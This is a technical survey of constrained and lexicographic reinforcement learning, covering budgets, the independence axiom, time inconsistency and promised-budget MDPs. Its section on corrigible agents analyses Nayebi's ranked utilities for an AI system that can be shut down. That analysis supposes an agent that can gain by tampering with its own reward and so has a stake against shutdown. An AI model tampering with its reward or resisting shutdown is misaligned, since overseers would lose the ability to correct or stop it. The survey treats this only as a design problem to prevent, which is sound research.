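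A limit on the actual number of complaints is compatible with independence. The operator can assign each record of 1,000 deliveries a utility equal to its total reward, minus a large penalty if it contains more than 500 complaints, and then maximise expected utility. This goal breaks only the fifth axiom, because the value of another fast delivery depends on how many complaints there have already been. In such cases, the mistake is to state a limit on what actually happens as a limit on an average, and checking for independence helps to reveal this mismatch.

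Some limits concern probabilities. For example, a regulator might require that the chance of a serious accident at a plant stay below one in a million per year. Any single year either contains an accident or doesn't, so no utility function over complete records can express the cap exactly. A defender of the independence axiom would say that the regulator should put a price on accidents instead. The regulator might reply that nobody can agree on the price, or that a cap is easier to enforce. These are good reasons to adopt a cap as a rule, but they don't show that the underlying goal is itself a cap.

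Fairness challenges independence more directly. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond criticised Harsanyi's theorem that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Diamond argued that it can be better to give two people equal chances of a benefit than to give it to one of them outright. In a 1989 version by the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she strictly prefers to toss a coin. Like the robot operator, she prefers a mixture to both of the options it mixes, so the same proof shows that her preferences break independence, though few people would call her irrational.

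The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Receiving the treat after a fair toss is different from receiving it through favouritism, so the toss doesn't mix the two original options, and independence no longer applies to them. This reply is plausible for the mother, because the fairness of the procedure is part of what she cares about. But if people may redescribe outcomes whenever a preference breaks the axiom, no preference can break it, and the axiom has no content. Anyone who gives this reply therefore needs an independent reason to think the two outcomes differ.

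The robot's operator has no such reason. A pedestrian who complains about a fast delivery has the same complaint whether or not the robot tossed a coin first. The operator values the coin toss only because it lowers the average cost. To redescribe the outcomes, the operator would have to record in each one how likely the robot had been to drive fast, but that probability is a property of the policy, not of anything that happened on the street.

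The contradiction also arises in Pitis's framework, because Pitis's proof treats a randomising policy as a lottery over the policies it mixes. The framework's prospects include the policy, so tossing a coin could otherwise count as an outcome in its own right. Pitis declines to argue for most of the standard axioms, noting that decision theorists have debated them for years.

Evidence about how people behave doesn't settle the dispute. Psychologists, including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have documented many ways human choices depart from the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from behaviour, so a person can have a rational goal and pursue it badly. This is convincing for mistakes that people would correct on reflection, but less so for the mother, who would still want to toss the coin after hearing the axiom explained.

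The fairness cases make it hard to hold that every rational goal must satisfy independence, but they do little to justify budgets in particular. The mother has a reason to value the coin toss itself, but that reason doesn't explain why the operator should care about an expected cost instead of the costs that actually occur.

### Survival limits in living things

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) look for such a reason in biology. In a 2026 revision, they accept the Markov Reward Theorem but argue that living things have goals that break its axioms. They distinguish an organism's ultimate goal, to persist and reproduce, from the many goals that serve it, such as regulating temperature, acidity and water balance.

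Hamidi and Deacon concede that having many drives does not by itself defeat the reward hypothesis. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and if their relative importance changes with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. Their argument depends instead on the form of a drive. Temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so an organism must keep each within bounds and gains little from pushing it further. They compare an animal that gathers food while keeping risk within a "survival budget" to a constrained MDP, and note that the animal's best policy may be to forage only half the time.

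The comparison is weaker than it looks because lethal limits apply to actual values, not averages. An animal whose body temperature alternated between 27°C and 47°C would die despite its healthy average of 37°C. A scalar reward can easily express such a limit. If the state includes body temperature, and the animal receives a reward of 1 for each moment it is alive and nothing after death, maximising the expected total already gives it a reason to stay within the limits.

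A limit on the risk of death constrains an expected value, so it can break the independence axiom. But Hamidi and Deacon give no evidence that animals keep their risk below a fixed level rather than weigh it against food. An animal that accepts more danger as it gets hungrier could be making this trade-off, which a single reward can describe.

In their closing discussion, Hamidi and Deacon instead say that independence fails because an organism's preferences shift with its context and internal state. This conflicts with their earlier concession that the state can account for such shifts. An animal that prefers water when thirsty and food when hungry has consistent preferences once the state includes its thirst and hunger.

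Hamidi and Deacon also argue that the ultimate goal of persisting breaks completeness. Evolution produces organisms with very different ways of life, such as grass and grasshoppers, and nothing determines which is better. This may be true, but completeness concerns the preferences of a single agent or designer, and no organism has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper. Hamidi and Deacon add that survival is a threshold that an organism either meets or doesn't. But such a threshold gives a complete ranking with two levels, because all the ways of surviving are tied and completeness allows ties.

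Some of their evidence comes from a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, in which individual dopamine neurons responded to different features of an outcome instead of all carrying the same reward signal. They also cite experiments by Dulberg and colleagues in which artificial agents made up of several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with a single reward. These findings suggest that keeping objectives separate helps an agent learn. They don't show whether the goal the agent ends up serving breaks any of the axioms, since a system with many internal signals can still rank outcomes as a single utility function would.

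## Utilities in strict order of priority, 1954 to 2025

A constrained goal can break both independence and continuity. An agent that gives up only continuity can still judge options by expected utility, but it may need several utilities in strict order of priority. It compares two options on the most important utility and uses the next one only to break a tie. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way.

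Melvin Hausner proved the underlying theorem in 1954. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state it as follows: a ranking of lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if some list of utilities $(u_1, \dots, u_d)$ reproduces it lexicographically, with each later utility used only to break ties in the earlier ones. For example, a lottery with utilities (0.9, 2) ranks above one with (0.8, 100) but below one with (0.9, 3). Each utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of that utility over its outcomes. If continuity also holds, one utility is enough, and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

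Preferences leave more freedom in choosing the list than in choosing a single utility function. One can rescale each utility in the list, and also add any multiple of a higher-priority utility to a lower-priority one, without changing the preferences. The lower-priority utility matters only when two options tie on the higher-priority one, and then the addition changes both options' values by the same amount.

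A finite list of utilities is always enough when there are finitely many outcomes, but infinitely many outcomes may require an infinite list. One example is an agent that, for every length of life, values any chance of living longer above everything that could happen within that length. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, published in 1971, treats the finite case separately. Shakerinava and colleagues apply the finite version to histories of unlimited length, so they must also assume that there are only finitely many levels of priority.

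### Safety first

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many utilities an agent needs and what they measure. Shakerinava and colleagues propose an axiom, Safety First, that leads to exactly two. It concerns an outcome $o^\dagger$, such as a fatal accident, that is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one:

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ and all safe lotteries } p \text{ and } q.$$

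They assume continuity only among safe lotteries. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* had already proved a similar theorem, in which preferences are continuous within one set of options and those options are incommensurable with any outside it.

Together with independence, Safety First implies that the option with the lower chance of an accident is always better. Suppose one option has a 1% chance of an accident and another has a 2% chance. By independence, the agent can remove the 1% chance they share. The rest of the safer option then has no risk, while the rest of the other has a risk of about 1%, so the safer option ranks higher under Safety First. If the two chances are equal, removing them leaves two safe lotteries, which the agent ranks by ordinary expected utility.

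A lottery that is safe with probability $\alpha$, and in that case gives the safe lottery $p$, therefore has the utility

$$u = \left(\alpha - 1,\; \alpha\, u'(p)\right),$$

where $u'$ is an ordinary utility function for safe outcomes. The first entry is minus the probability of an accident.

To extend this to sequences, Shakerinava and colleagues add a version of the memorylessness axiom from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's 2022 paper. If an event $e$ is neither an accident nor the end of the process, and the future $\tau$ follows it, then

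$$u(e\cdot\tau) = \left(u_1(\tau),\; (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\right).$$

The factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the future is safe. Suppose the agent earns 5 now, and its future is safe with probability 0.9 and worth 4 if safe. Without discounting, the safety utility is $-0.1$ and the reward utility is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 4 = 8.1$.

Under the axiom, all accidents are equally bad, so any reward the agent collected before an accident no longer counts. The safety entry also has no discount, so an accident a thousand steps from now counts as much as an immediate one.

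### A deterministic policy for every start

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite MDP with lexicographic utilities has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. The proof starts with the top-priority utility and keeps only the actions that are best for it in each state. All policies that use only these actions are equally good for that utility, so the next utility defines an ordinary MDP with the remaining actions. Repeating this step for each utility leaves at least one action in every state, and the choice of action does not depend on the starting state.

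The theorem requires every utility to have a discount below 1, which excludes the Safety First utility. The conclusion still holds for that utility if rewards are discounted. Let $v(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of an accident from state $s$. If the agent always takes an action that keeps the average of $v$ at the next step equal to its current value, the chance of an accident within any number of steps never exceeds $v(s)$. The agent therefore achieves the lowest risk, and the rest of the proof still applies.

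Unlike optimal policies for lexicographic goals, those for CMDPs may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the independence axiom, which lexicographic goals satisfy and CMDPs can violate. An operator who puts avoiding complaints strictly first wants the delivery robot always to drive slowly, and one who puts reward first wants it always to drive fast. Neither operator gains by randomising, because under independence a mixture is never better than both of its parts.

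### Constraint, penalty and priority compared

Suppose a robot can cross a building site by three routes. A detour takes 20 minutes and is safe, a path along the edge takes 12 minutes with a 1% risk of an accident, and going straight through takes 10 minutes with a 5% risk. The designer wants both time and risk to be low.

| Method | Setting | Best policy | Average minutes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
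| Constraint | Risk at most 0.5% | Coin toss between detour and edge | 16 | 0.5% |
| Constraint | Risk at most 1% | Edge | 12 | 1% |
| Constraint | No risk | Detour | 20 | 0 |
| Penalty | 40 minutes per accident | Straight through | 10 | 5% |
| Penalty | 200 minutes per accident | Edge | 12 | 1% |
| Penalty | 1,000 minutes per accident | Detour | 20 | 0 |
| Priority | Risk first, then time | Detour | 20 | 0 |

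In a similar path-planning example, Shakerinava and colleagues note that a constraint with a threshold of zero gives the same path as lexicographic optimisation. The two methods differ when zero risk is impossible. If the detour had a 0.1% risk, no policy would satisfy the constraint, but the lexicographic method would still choose the detour.

In effect, the lexicographic method sets the budget at the lowest achievable risk. The policies that meet this budget form a corner, an edge or a larger face of the polytope of achievable totals, and at least one of the fastest is at a corner. Because the budget never cuts through the middle of an edge, the robot doesn't need to flip a coin.

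### When one large weight is enough

In the table, any penalty above 800 minutes per accident gives the lexicographic solution. A finite MDP whose utilities share one discount factor always has such a penalty. It has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a positive gap $g$ between the lowest risk and the next lowest. If $D$ is the largest difference in reward between two policies, a penalty above $D/g$ makes even the smallest avoidable risk outweigh any possible gain in reward. Here $D/g$ is $10/0.01 = 1{,}000$, slightly more than necessary. To cover every starting state, the designer can compute the bound for each and use the largest.

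*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same device in a linear program. It uses the input to compute an integer weight that gives exactly the lexicographic solutions. No weight gives exactly the solutions under the 0.5% constraint, because the coin toss is optimal only at a weight of 800 minutes per accident, where it ties with always taking the edge.

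In a known environment, a scalar reward with a large enough weight on accidents can make the lexicographic optimum the only best policy, but it can't rank every policy correctly. Suppose the robot goes straight through on 19.8% of trips and takes the detour on the rest. Its risk is 0.99%, lower than if it always took the edge, so the lexicographic order ranks this mixture higher. But at 1,000 minutes per accident, the mixture scores 27.9 minutes and the edge scores 22, so the weighted sum ranks the edge higher. A larger weight would correct this pair but misrank another with a smaller difference in risk.

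The weight also depends on the environment. If the edge had a risk of 0.01%, the penalty would have to exceed 80,000 minutes. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that simpler scalar rewards may suffice when the environment is known and fixed, but argue for lexicographic utilities as a way to state goals before the environment is known. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Nangue Tasse and colleagues for choosing the reward of unsafe final states. The method aims to make an optimal policy minimise the chance of reaching those states, and it uses the environment's diameter and how far the agent can control the environment.

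A carelessly designed scalar reward can reverse the priorities it is meant to encode. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose research ideas using a reward it calls lexicographic, based on five primary and four secondary yes-or-no checks. An idea that passes at least four primary checks scores one point for each primary check it passes. Any other idea scores one point for each check it passes, primary or secondary. An idea that passes three primary checks and all four secondary ones therefore scores 7, while one that passes all five primary checks scores only 5.

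### Learning with ranked objectives

*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) gave an early learning algorithm for ranked objectives. It adapts Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Here the agent keeps a separate estimate for each objective. When it updates the estimate for the second objective, it considers only future actions that are best for the first.

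Gábor and colleagues' main example is a hungry donkey between two plates of food. While it eats from one, someone may steal the other. The donkey should eat enough to survive and, subject to that, lose as few plates as possible. They observe that a lower-priority objective affects the choice of policy only if several policies tie on the higher one. They create ties by capping the food total at the amount the donkey needs, so that all policies that provide enough food tie.

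The cap turns a constraint into a ranked objective only approximately. Suppose the donkey needs one meal on average, and a policy gives it an even chance of none or two. The policy meets the constraint, but the algorithm rejects it because it caps each possible future at one meal before averaging, which gives half a meal. Gábor and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can lose optimal solutions. In a note added in 2004, they thank a reader for finding a problem with their original conversion of the constrained problem.

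They also tested a related algorithm on noughts and crosses, with winning or drawing as the first objective and finishing quickly as the second. Against opponents that played partly or wholly at random, the agent avoided losing in 96% to 100% of possible games, compared with 74% to 76% for an agent with one objective. The second objective helped mainly by making the agent try unfamiliar moves. The single-objective agent did about as well once it explored more, so the result is little evidence for or against ranking objectives.

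In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) note that the few earlier methods for tasks with strictly ordered objectives were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply, and that some agents using these methods never reached their goal.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues proved that two families of algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies under certain conditions. One extends Q-learning so that the agent keeps the actions whose estimated value for the first reward is within a small tolerance of the best, then chooses among them by the second reward. The other adjusts a policy directly, improving the second reward while Lagrange multipliers hold the first near its best value. This is a constrained problem in which the algorithm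 learns the limit instead of receiving it from the designer. The guarantees apply only to the final policy, so the agent may be unsafe while it learns.

*LPPG-RL* (2025) handles continuous actions without hand-set weights. At each update, it searches for a policy change compatible with every higher-priority objective.

### Ranked utilities for corrigible agents

An AI system is corrigible if people can correct it or shut it down without it resisting. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five separate utilities for such a system. In order of priority, they reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and being useful.

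Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the agent maximises one weighted sum, $\alpha_1U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5U_5$. As in a finite MDP, finite weights are enough to keep the priority order because violations have a minimum size. For instance, the agent scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, with nothing in between. If usefulness ranges from −1 to 1 and any irreversible effect scores −1, then weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions for a single decision. An agent that waits scores at least $7-4-3-1 = -1$, even if it lies and causes an irreversible effect, while an agent that acts without approval scores at most $-7+4+1 = -2$.

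If an irreversible effect can score as little as −0.001, its weight must be more than 2,000 times the weight on usefulness. If the score can be arbitrarily close to zero, no finite weight is large enough.

The guarantee is much weaker over many steps, because one decision can affect every later reward. Nayebi requires the margin in favour of each safe choice to exceed $2M\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $M$ is the sum of the weights, with usefulness counted at its largest value. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is at most $\alpha_4$. Since $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are larger than $\alpha_4$, and Nayebi's conditions make $\alpha_1$ more than 1.5 times $\alpha_4$, $M$ exceeds $4.5\,\alpha_4$. The requirement can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 0.1, which means a reward two steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its value. Nayebi gives a looser limit of up to 1/3 and suggests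 clipping rewards for higher discount factors. Clipping the combined reward doesn't help, because it shrinks the margin too.

Nayebi also argues that no single scalar reward can make an agent corrigible across a certain class of environments. The proof assumes that the agent earns nothing after a shutdown and can earn more by tampering with its reward than in any other way. This is a good argument against relying on a task reward alone, but not against scalar reward in general, since Nayebi's own agent maximises a single number.

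### How often the lower priority counts

The main objection to a strict order is that the smallest gain in safety outweighs any amount of reward. A robot that puts safety first would take an hour's detour to reduce its risk from 1 in a million to 0.99 in a million. If leaving the depot added any risk, the robot would stay there. Few people have such preferences, since most accept a small risk of death when they drive to a shop. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic goals suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon.

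Uncertainty about the risks makes the problem worse. In an example by Shakerinava and colleagues, each dangerous state leads to disaster with probability exactly 0.1, so two paths can tie on safety and reward can decide between them. But estimated risks almost never tie. If a robot tries two routes 10,000 times each and both have a true risk of 1%, each estimate will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points. The robot will choose whichever route happened to have fewer accidents, and if that route is much slower, it will give up reward without becoming any safer.

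The objection is weaker when many policies achieve a perfect score. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that minimises its expected violations of norms first and maximises reward last. If several actions violate no norm, they tie at zero, and the agent chooses among them by reward. Lower priorities may therefore affect the choices of an agent with reliable rules about what counts as a violation, but they usually won't if the agent has to estimate small probabilities.

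The usual remedy is slack, which lets the agent fall slightly short on a higher priority to do better on a lower one. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) introduced a planning algorithm that uses slack and tested it on semi-autonomous driving. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and Zilberstein) extended it to agents that can't observe the full state. Their car minimises its time on the road and maximises the time it drives itself, so with slack it can accept a slightly slower route that needs less human driving. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used slack to reduce the harmful side effects of an agent's main task, with good results in three test domains.

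Slack changes the theory substantially because it can break transitivity, which strict priorities satisfy. Suppose the designer of the building-site robot ignores differences in risk of up to 4 percentage points. The designer then prefers the edge over the detour because it is faster, and prefers going straight through over the edge for the same reason. But the designer also prefers the detour over going straight through, because the detour is safer by 5 points, so the preferences form a cycle.

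Measuring slack from the safest available policy removes the circle, but makes the choice depend on options the robot doesn't use. When all three routes are open, the robot takes the edge. If the detour closes, the edge becomes the safest route. Going straight through is now within 4 points of the safest route, so the robot switches to it, even though it is more dangerous than the edge.

Slack can also accumulate if the agent applies it at every step, as in the algorithm of *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025). For an objective that adds up over time, a slack of 0.1 percentage points of risk per step could allow up to 10 extra points over 100 steps.

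A fixed threshold avoids these problems, but a fixed threshold on an expected total is a budget. If the designer accepts any risk up to 0.5% and then minimises time, the best policy is again to toss a coin between the detour and the edge, and preferring that coin toss to either route violates the independence axiom.

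## Keeping to a budget over time, and rewards on an enlarged state, 1996 to 2026

An agent with a budget on an expected total may have reason to abandon its plan partway through. Suppose a fair coin sends the delivery robot to area L or area R. Driving slowly earns 4 in either area at no cost. Driving fast costs 1 in either area, and earns 10 in L but 6 in R. The operator limits the expected cost, measured before the coin toss, to 0.5.

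For the same cost, driving fast adds 6 to the reward in L and only 2 in R, so the best plan is to use the whole budget in L by driving fast there and slowly in R. This gives an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 0.5.

Suppose the coin has sent the robot to L, and the robot solves its problem again with the same budget. Driving fast has a cost of 1, which is over the budget, so the original plan now looks infeasible. In R, the plan looks too cautious, because the robot could drive fast half the time and earn 5 instead of 4. A robot that recalculates in this way tosses a coin in whichever area it reaches to decide whether to drive fast, and earns 7 on average in L and 5 in R. Its overall average is 6, one less than under the original plan, at the same expected cost of 0.5.

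A plan is time-inconsistent if the agent would reject it once under way, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Unconstrained MDPs avoid this problem because, by Bellman's principle of optimality, an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it can reach. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a constrained problem can have a unique optimal policy that violates this principle. This happens because the optimal policy depends on the starting distribution, as described earlier, and reaching L partway through a plan differs from starting there.

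Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through Haviv's example. A system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, averaged over runs. Half of all runs enter a region that earns nothing and has bad states 20% of the time. The other half reach a state where the agent chooses between a region earning $10 per step and one earning $20. The $20 region has bad states 10% of the time, so choosing it would bring the average to 15%, which is over the limit. The agent therefore has to choose the safer $10 region. Yet an agent that started in the state where this choice is made could choose the $20 region, because 10% is below 12.5%.

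Chong and colleagues show that the original plan is still optimal at the point of choice if the limit there accounts for the other runs. The unlucky half use 20%, which leaves 5% for the rest. The same correction gives the delivery robot a budget of 1 in L and 0 in R, so it has no reason to change its plan.

They also prove that, under suitable conditions, the same Lagrange multiplier works in every state the plan reaches, even though the right budget changes along the way. A delivery robot whose reward is reduced by 4 per unit of cost drives fast in L and slowly in R, and would make the same choices before or after the coin toss. In this example the budget falls on a corner of the achievable totals, so a weighted reward makes the right plan the only best one. With a budget of 0.6, the robot should also drive fast on a fifth of its visits to R, and other plans again earn the same weighted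 reward as the right one.

Changing the limit along the way can have odd results. In another example by Chong and colleagues, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average, and might win a lottery. Someone who loses and saves is broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best plan is to squander the money after a win. The many losing runs leave so much of the limit unused that the few winning runs can't use it up, so the winner is free to squander only because of losses that did not happen.

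### Limits on averages, runs and remaining costs

A designer who finds this unacceptable can, instead of limiting the average over runs, keep the total cost within the budget on every run or limit the expected remaining cost after every history the agent might experience. The table applies a limit of 0.5 to the delivery robot in each of these ways.

| What the limit covers | Best policy | Expected reward | Expected cost in L | Expected cost in R |
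|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average over runs | Fast in L, slow in R | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| What remains after every history | Coin toss in both areas | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every run | Always slow | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If costs are never negative and there is no discounting, a limit on every run implies the same limit after every history, which implies the same limit on the average. Which limit is right depends on who bears the cost. An operator who pays a fine for each complaint cares about the average over many deliveries, much as a developer might limit a language model's average harm over prompts. But a pedestrian in L gains nothing from the robot's caution in R, so a limit on the average may not protect them.

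Haviv recommended limits that apply to every run, which avoid the violation of Bellman's principle. *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) had already studied such limits, requiring the long-run average cost to stay below a given value with probability one. But no policy can meet such a limit in Haviv's example, because whatever the agent does, half of the runs enter the region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states.

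Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only the consequences of decisions. In Haviv's example, the designer would put no limit on the unavoidable region and a separate limit on each region the agent can choose, so the agent could take the one with more reward. This works well when chance alone produces the unavoidable cost. But the delivery robot makes a decision in both areas, so separate limits of 0.5 give the result in the middle row of the table and lose a unit of reward.

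Separate limits also need separate multipliers. With a limit of 0.5 in each area, the multiplier that makes the two speeds equally good is 6 in L and 2 in R. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that limits at every point of a continuous state space need infinitely many multipliers, whereas a single multiplier applies the same penalty rate everywhere. Szepesvári mentions in his notes to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that the DeepMind method described earlier also uses a neural network to predict the multipliers from the state. He adds that an agent that must meet limits from many starting states may need memory to avoid losing much reward.

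### When limits apply after every history

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show why memory helps. In their model, each state $s$ has its own limit $\theta(s)$. After every history $h$ that the agent can reach, ending in state $s_t$, the policy must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,c(S_{t+k},A_{t+k})\;\middle|\;h\right]\le\theta(s_t).$$

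Costs the agent has already incurred don't count. The model suits a robot that reaches a crowded passage, where people want the remaining risk to be acceptable, no matter how low the risk was when the robot set out.

In their example, an agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and both lead to state 3. It can earn a reward only in state 3, by taking an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 in state 1 and 1 in states 2 and 3. An agent without memory can never take the action, because doing so would break the limit in state 1. An agent that remembers where it started can take the action after state 2 and avoid it after state 1, for an expected reward of $\gamma/2$.

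Memory never helps in an ordinary CMDP, but here the limits distinguish between histories that end in the same state.

Memory also makes the computation easier. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, even if the policy may slightly exceed the limits. Their proof uses a logic puzzle made of clauses, each offering three conditions such as "$x$ is true" or "$y$ is false". The agent lands on a random clause, picks one of its conditions and moves to a state for that variable, where its action amounts to declaring the variable true or false. An agent without memory must treat each variable the same way after every clause, so it has to solve the puzzle to earn the most. An agent with memory can earn the most without solving the puzzle, because it can treat $x$ as true after one clause and false after another.

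Their algorithm finds, for each state, the set of all pairs of expected reward and expected cost that the agent can achieve from there within the limits. The agent then carries one such pair $v$ as its target. At each step, it finds action probabilities $\pi(a)$ and a new target $w(a,s')$ for each action and next state, such that

$$v=\sum_a \pi(a)\left[\big(r(s,a),\,c(s,a)\big)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(a,s')\right].$$

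The agent draws an action, observes the next state and adopts the matching target. It only has to remember the current target, however long the history.

The algorithm computes the sets by starting with a square that contains every conceivable pair and repeatedly discarding pairs that exceed the state's limit or that no split of this kind can produce. It has to start from large sets because empty ones would also satisfy these conditions. Rounding to a grid makes it stop after finitely many iterations. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The resulting policy earns within $\epsilon$ of the best feasible reward and exceeds each limit by at most $\delta$.

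In a test with four states and five actions, the sets converged after 37 rounds. The method requires known transition probabilities, and its grid grows exponentially with the number of costs.

Limits of this kind only partly remove the time inconsistency. The plan never becomes infeasible, but it can still look too cautious. In the three-state example, an agent that came from state 1 must avoid the rewarding action in state 3, although an agent starting in state 3 could take it.

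### Putting the remaining budget in the state

Defenders of scalar reward can reply that these difficulties come from a poor description of the state. Szepesvári's theorem is that CMDPs cannot be recast as MDPs "with identical state-action spaces", so it does not rule out an equivalent MDP with richer states. An agent's past spending may belong in the state, just as a patient's last dose can.

This reply works for limits that must hold on every run. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study budgets that the agent must stay within at every moment, with probability one. Their example is fuel, because "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". Refuelling counts as a negative cost.

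An agent with such a budget needs to remember how much of it has been used. Suppose the delivery robot makes two deliveries and may never cause more than one complaint. The first delivery causes a complaint half the time, whatever the robot does. On the second, driving fast earns 10 and causes a complaint, while driving slowly earns 4. If the robot remembers whether the first delivery caused a complaint, it can drive fast whenever it didn't, and earns 7 on average from the second delivery, rather than the 4 it would earn if it forgot and always had to drive slowly.

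McMahan and Zhu add the total cost so far to the state and remove every action that might push the total over the budget. The result is an ordinary MDP with the original reward, and its optimal policies solve the constrained problem. The agent no longer needs to randomise, because if a feasible policy chooses at random between two actions, both must keep the total within the budget, so the agent can take the better one.

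The enlarged MDP can be huge, because the number of possible totals may double at each step. The knapsack problem is a special case, so the problem is NP-hard, though it becomes tractable when the costs have few digits. With two or more budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. Rounding the costs down gives a faster algorithm that earns at least the optimal reward but may overspend slightly. In experiments with one state and two actions, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The rounding method, allowed to overspend by up to 10%, took two seconds for 100 steps.

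Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, keep all the actions and change the reward instead. They add the remaining budget $z$ to the state. It starts at $B$, and after a cost $c$ it becomes

$$z'=\frac{z-c}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs. The division converts the remainder into the next step's units. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the agent spends 0.4 of a budget of 1, the remaining 0.6 can cover a cost of 1.2 at the next step. The agent earns its usual reward while $z$ is at least 0, and minus infinity once $z$ is negative.

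This change affects only the environment, so a designer can combine it with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. The budget is the starting value of $z$, so one trained agent can work with several budgets. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) varies that starting value during training to reduce violations while the agent learns. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents by writing the initial and remaining budgets into the text the agents read.

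Minus infinity is not a real number, so the exact version of *Sauté RL* does not use a scalar reward in Sutton's sense. In practice, Sootla and colleagues use a finite penalty, which they acknowledge solves the exact problem only approximately. With a penalty of 1,000, for example, an agent would accept a one-in-a-million chance of overspending to gain an extra reward of 0.01. Removing unsafe actions, as McMahan and Zhu do, avoids the infinite penalty, but then the list of available actions, not the reward, enforces the limit.

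Defenders of scalar reward concede little by accepting Szepesvári's claim that the original states were not enough, because the missing information is an ordinary fact about what the agent has spent. A limit on actual costs is also compatible with the independence axiom, so the theory of rational preferences does not rule out expressing it with a scalar reward.

### Promised budgets

Recording actual spending does not help with a limit on average spending. Suppose the delivery robot may spend at most 0.6 on average, counting from before the coin sends it to L or R. It has spent nothing when it chooses its speed, so its remaining budget is the same in both areas. But it should always drive fast in L and only a fifth of the time in R. A penalty for overspending would make it drive slowly in both.

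The robot needs to know how much of the expected budget its plan assigned to the area it has reached. Call this its promised budget. In state $s$ with a promised budget $b$, the agent chooses action probabilities $\pi(a)$ and a new promise $b'(a,s')$ for each action and next state, subject to

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b'(a,s')\right]\le b.$$

The agent receives the expected reward $\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(s,a)$ and moves to $s'$ with the promise $b'(a,s')$. This is an ordinary MDP with scalar rewards and its own Bellman equation, but its states include promises, and each action combines a distribution over the original actions with a way to split the budget.

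Before the coin toss, the delivery robot chooses promises $b_L$ and $b_R$ that average 0.6. It then drives fast with a probability equal to its promise, so its expected reward is

$$\tfrac12(4+6b_L)+\tfrac12(4+2b_R)=4+3b_L+b_R.$$

The best split is $b_L=1$ and $b_R=0.2$, which gives an expected reward of 7.2. A robot that knows its promise has no reason to change its plan when it arrives, so the time inconsistency disappears. The promises are the corrected limits that Chong and colleagues calculated, and the cost component of Gan and Mandal's targets works the same way.

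*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) uses this idea in a learning algorithm. The policy takes the current budget as an input and chooses the next budget along with each action. The next budget must not be below the lowest cost the agent can achieve from then on, or the agent could incur too much cost now by counting on a later cost that is impossibly low. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which learns from previously recorded data, deals with a similar problem by identifying which combinations of state and remaining budget are feasible.

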